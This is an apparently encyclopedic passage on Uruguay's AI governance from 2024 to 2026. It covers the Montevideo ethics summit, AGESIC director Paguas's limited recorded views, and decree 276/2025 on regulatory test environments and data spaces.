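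AGESIC also gave public servants AI training, which the OECD's *AI initiatives from Uruguay* lists separately from the national strategy. It is uncertain whether the training reached every central administration body, as the agency had planned in 2020.

### The Montevideo summit and Paguas's views

In 2024 Uruguay hosted and helped organise the second ministerial summit on the ethics of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. The first had taken place in Santiago, Chile, the year before. The governments approved a Montevideo Declaration and a regional roadmap for ethical AI covering 2024 and 2025. The roadmap includes studies of the environmental risks of AI. The governments also confirmed a permanent working group. Uruguay agreed to lead it, and CAF and UNESCO provide its technical secretariat.

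The declaration shares its name with an earlier one, which participants in Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting, adopted in March 2023. The earlier text called for AI that respects human rights and cultural diversity, and for stronger sovereignty and regulation in Latin American countries.

Besides the summit, AGESIC's AI diplomacy in this period included coordinating a working group with Chile's national AI centre under the regional digital agenda. Uruguay also joined the OECD's recommendation on AI in 2024 and was an observer on the Council of Europe committee that drafted the first binding treaty on AI.

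Whether Paguas spoke at the summit is not known. His clearest recorded comments on the subject are in his October 2023 slides, where he listed AI as a priority and called planning and data the "bases para la transformación digital" (foundations of digital transformation). These remarks suggest that he cared about data as a way to improve public services, but they contain no argument about AI.

Paguas made no known public statement on the risks of AI, how Uruguay should regulate it, or systems more advanced than those available at the time. The positions in the national strategy are those of AGESIC and the committee that approved it. As executive director, he was responsible for the agency's work and presumably supported the strategy, but he may not have agreed with every part of it or written any of it.

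### After March 2025

The Orsi government kept the AI strategy. Uruguay's national contact point added it to the OECD's international policy database on 9 July 2025, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025). The government also inherited a commitment to lead, during 2025, the AI working group of Digital Nations, an association of digitally advanced governments. In a presentation from 2025 or later, AGESIC's Maneiro still treated AI and data as a single policy area.

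Its main addition was the decree on test environments, number 276/2025, which the President and his ministers approved on 2 December 2025. AGESIC had written the draft, though it is unclear whether it began this work under Paguas. The procedure has several steps:

1. One or more public bodies propose a test environment, with a legal analysis and criteria for judging the results. Companies, universities and individuals can also apply, but they need a public body's support.
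2. A technical committee assesses the proposal within 60 working days, or 90 if it has good reason for delay. AGESIC chairs it, and the other permanent members are URCDP, the industry ministry and the national research and innovation agency.
3. AGESIC decides whether to approve the environment, but it cannot do so without the committee's favourable report.
4. The public body in charge can then invite participants, who must estimate any harm to the people affected and explain how they would compensate them.
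5. The environment closes after two years at most.

Only the public body with authority over a rule can grant an exemption from it, and the exemption cannot override the constitution or an act of Parliament. A test environment could therefore relax a ministry's own regulations but not the data protection law. This protects the public but makes the scheme less useful to companies whose main obstacle is a statute.

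The decree also covers "data spaces", shared arrangements through which companies, researchers and public bodies can reuse information held by the state and others. Projects involving personal information need a favourable opinion from URCDP. The technical committee can propose measures to support innovation as part of the national data and AI strategies, so the government evidently still regarded both strategies as current policy at the end of 2025.

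The committee first met on 22 January 2026, and Agesic issued the committee's internal rules the following month. The rules provide for weekly meetings, published minutes and majority decisions, with one vote per institution. A member that disagrees with a project's final assessment can submit a minority report.

There is no sign that the new government formally dropped either strategy. It is harder to tell how much of each the government has carried out, because it is unclear whether AGESIC completed the roadmap that was to assign the 70 AI actions to particular institutions.
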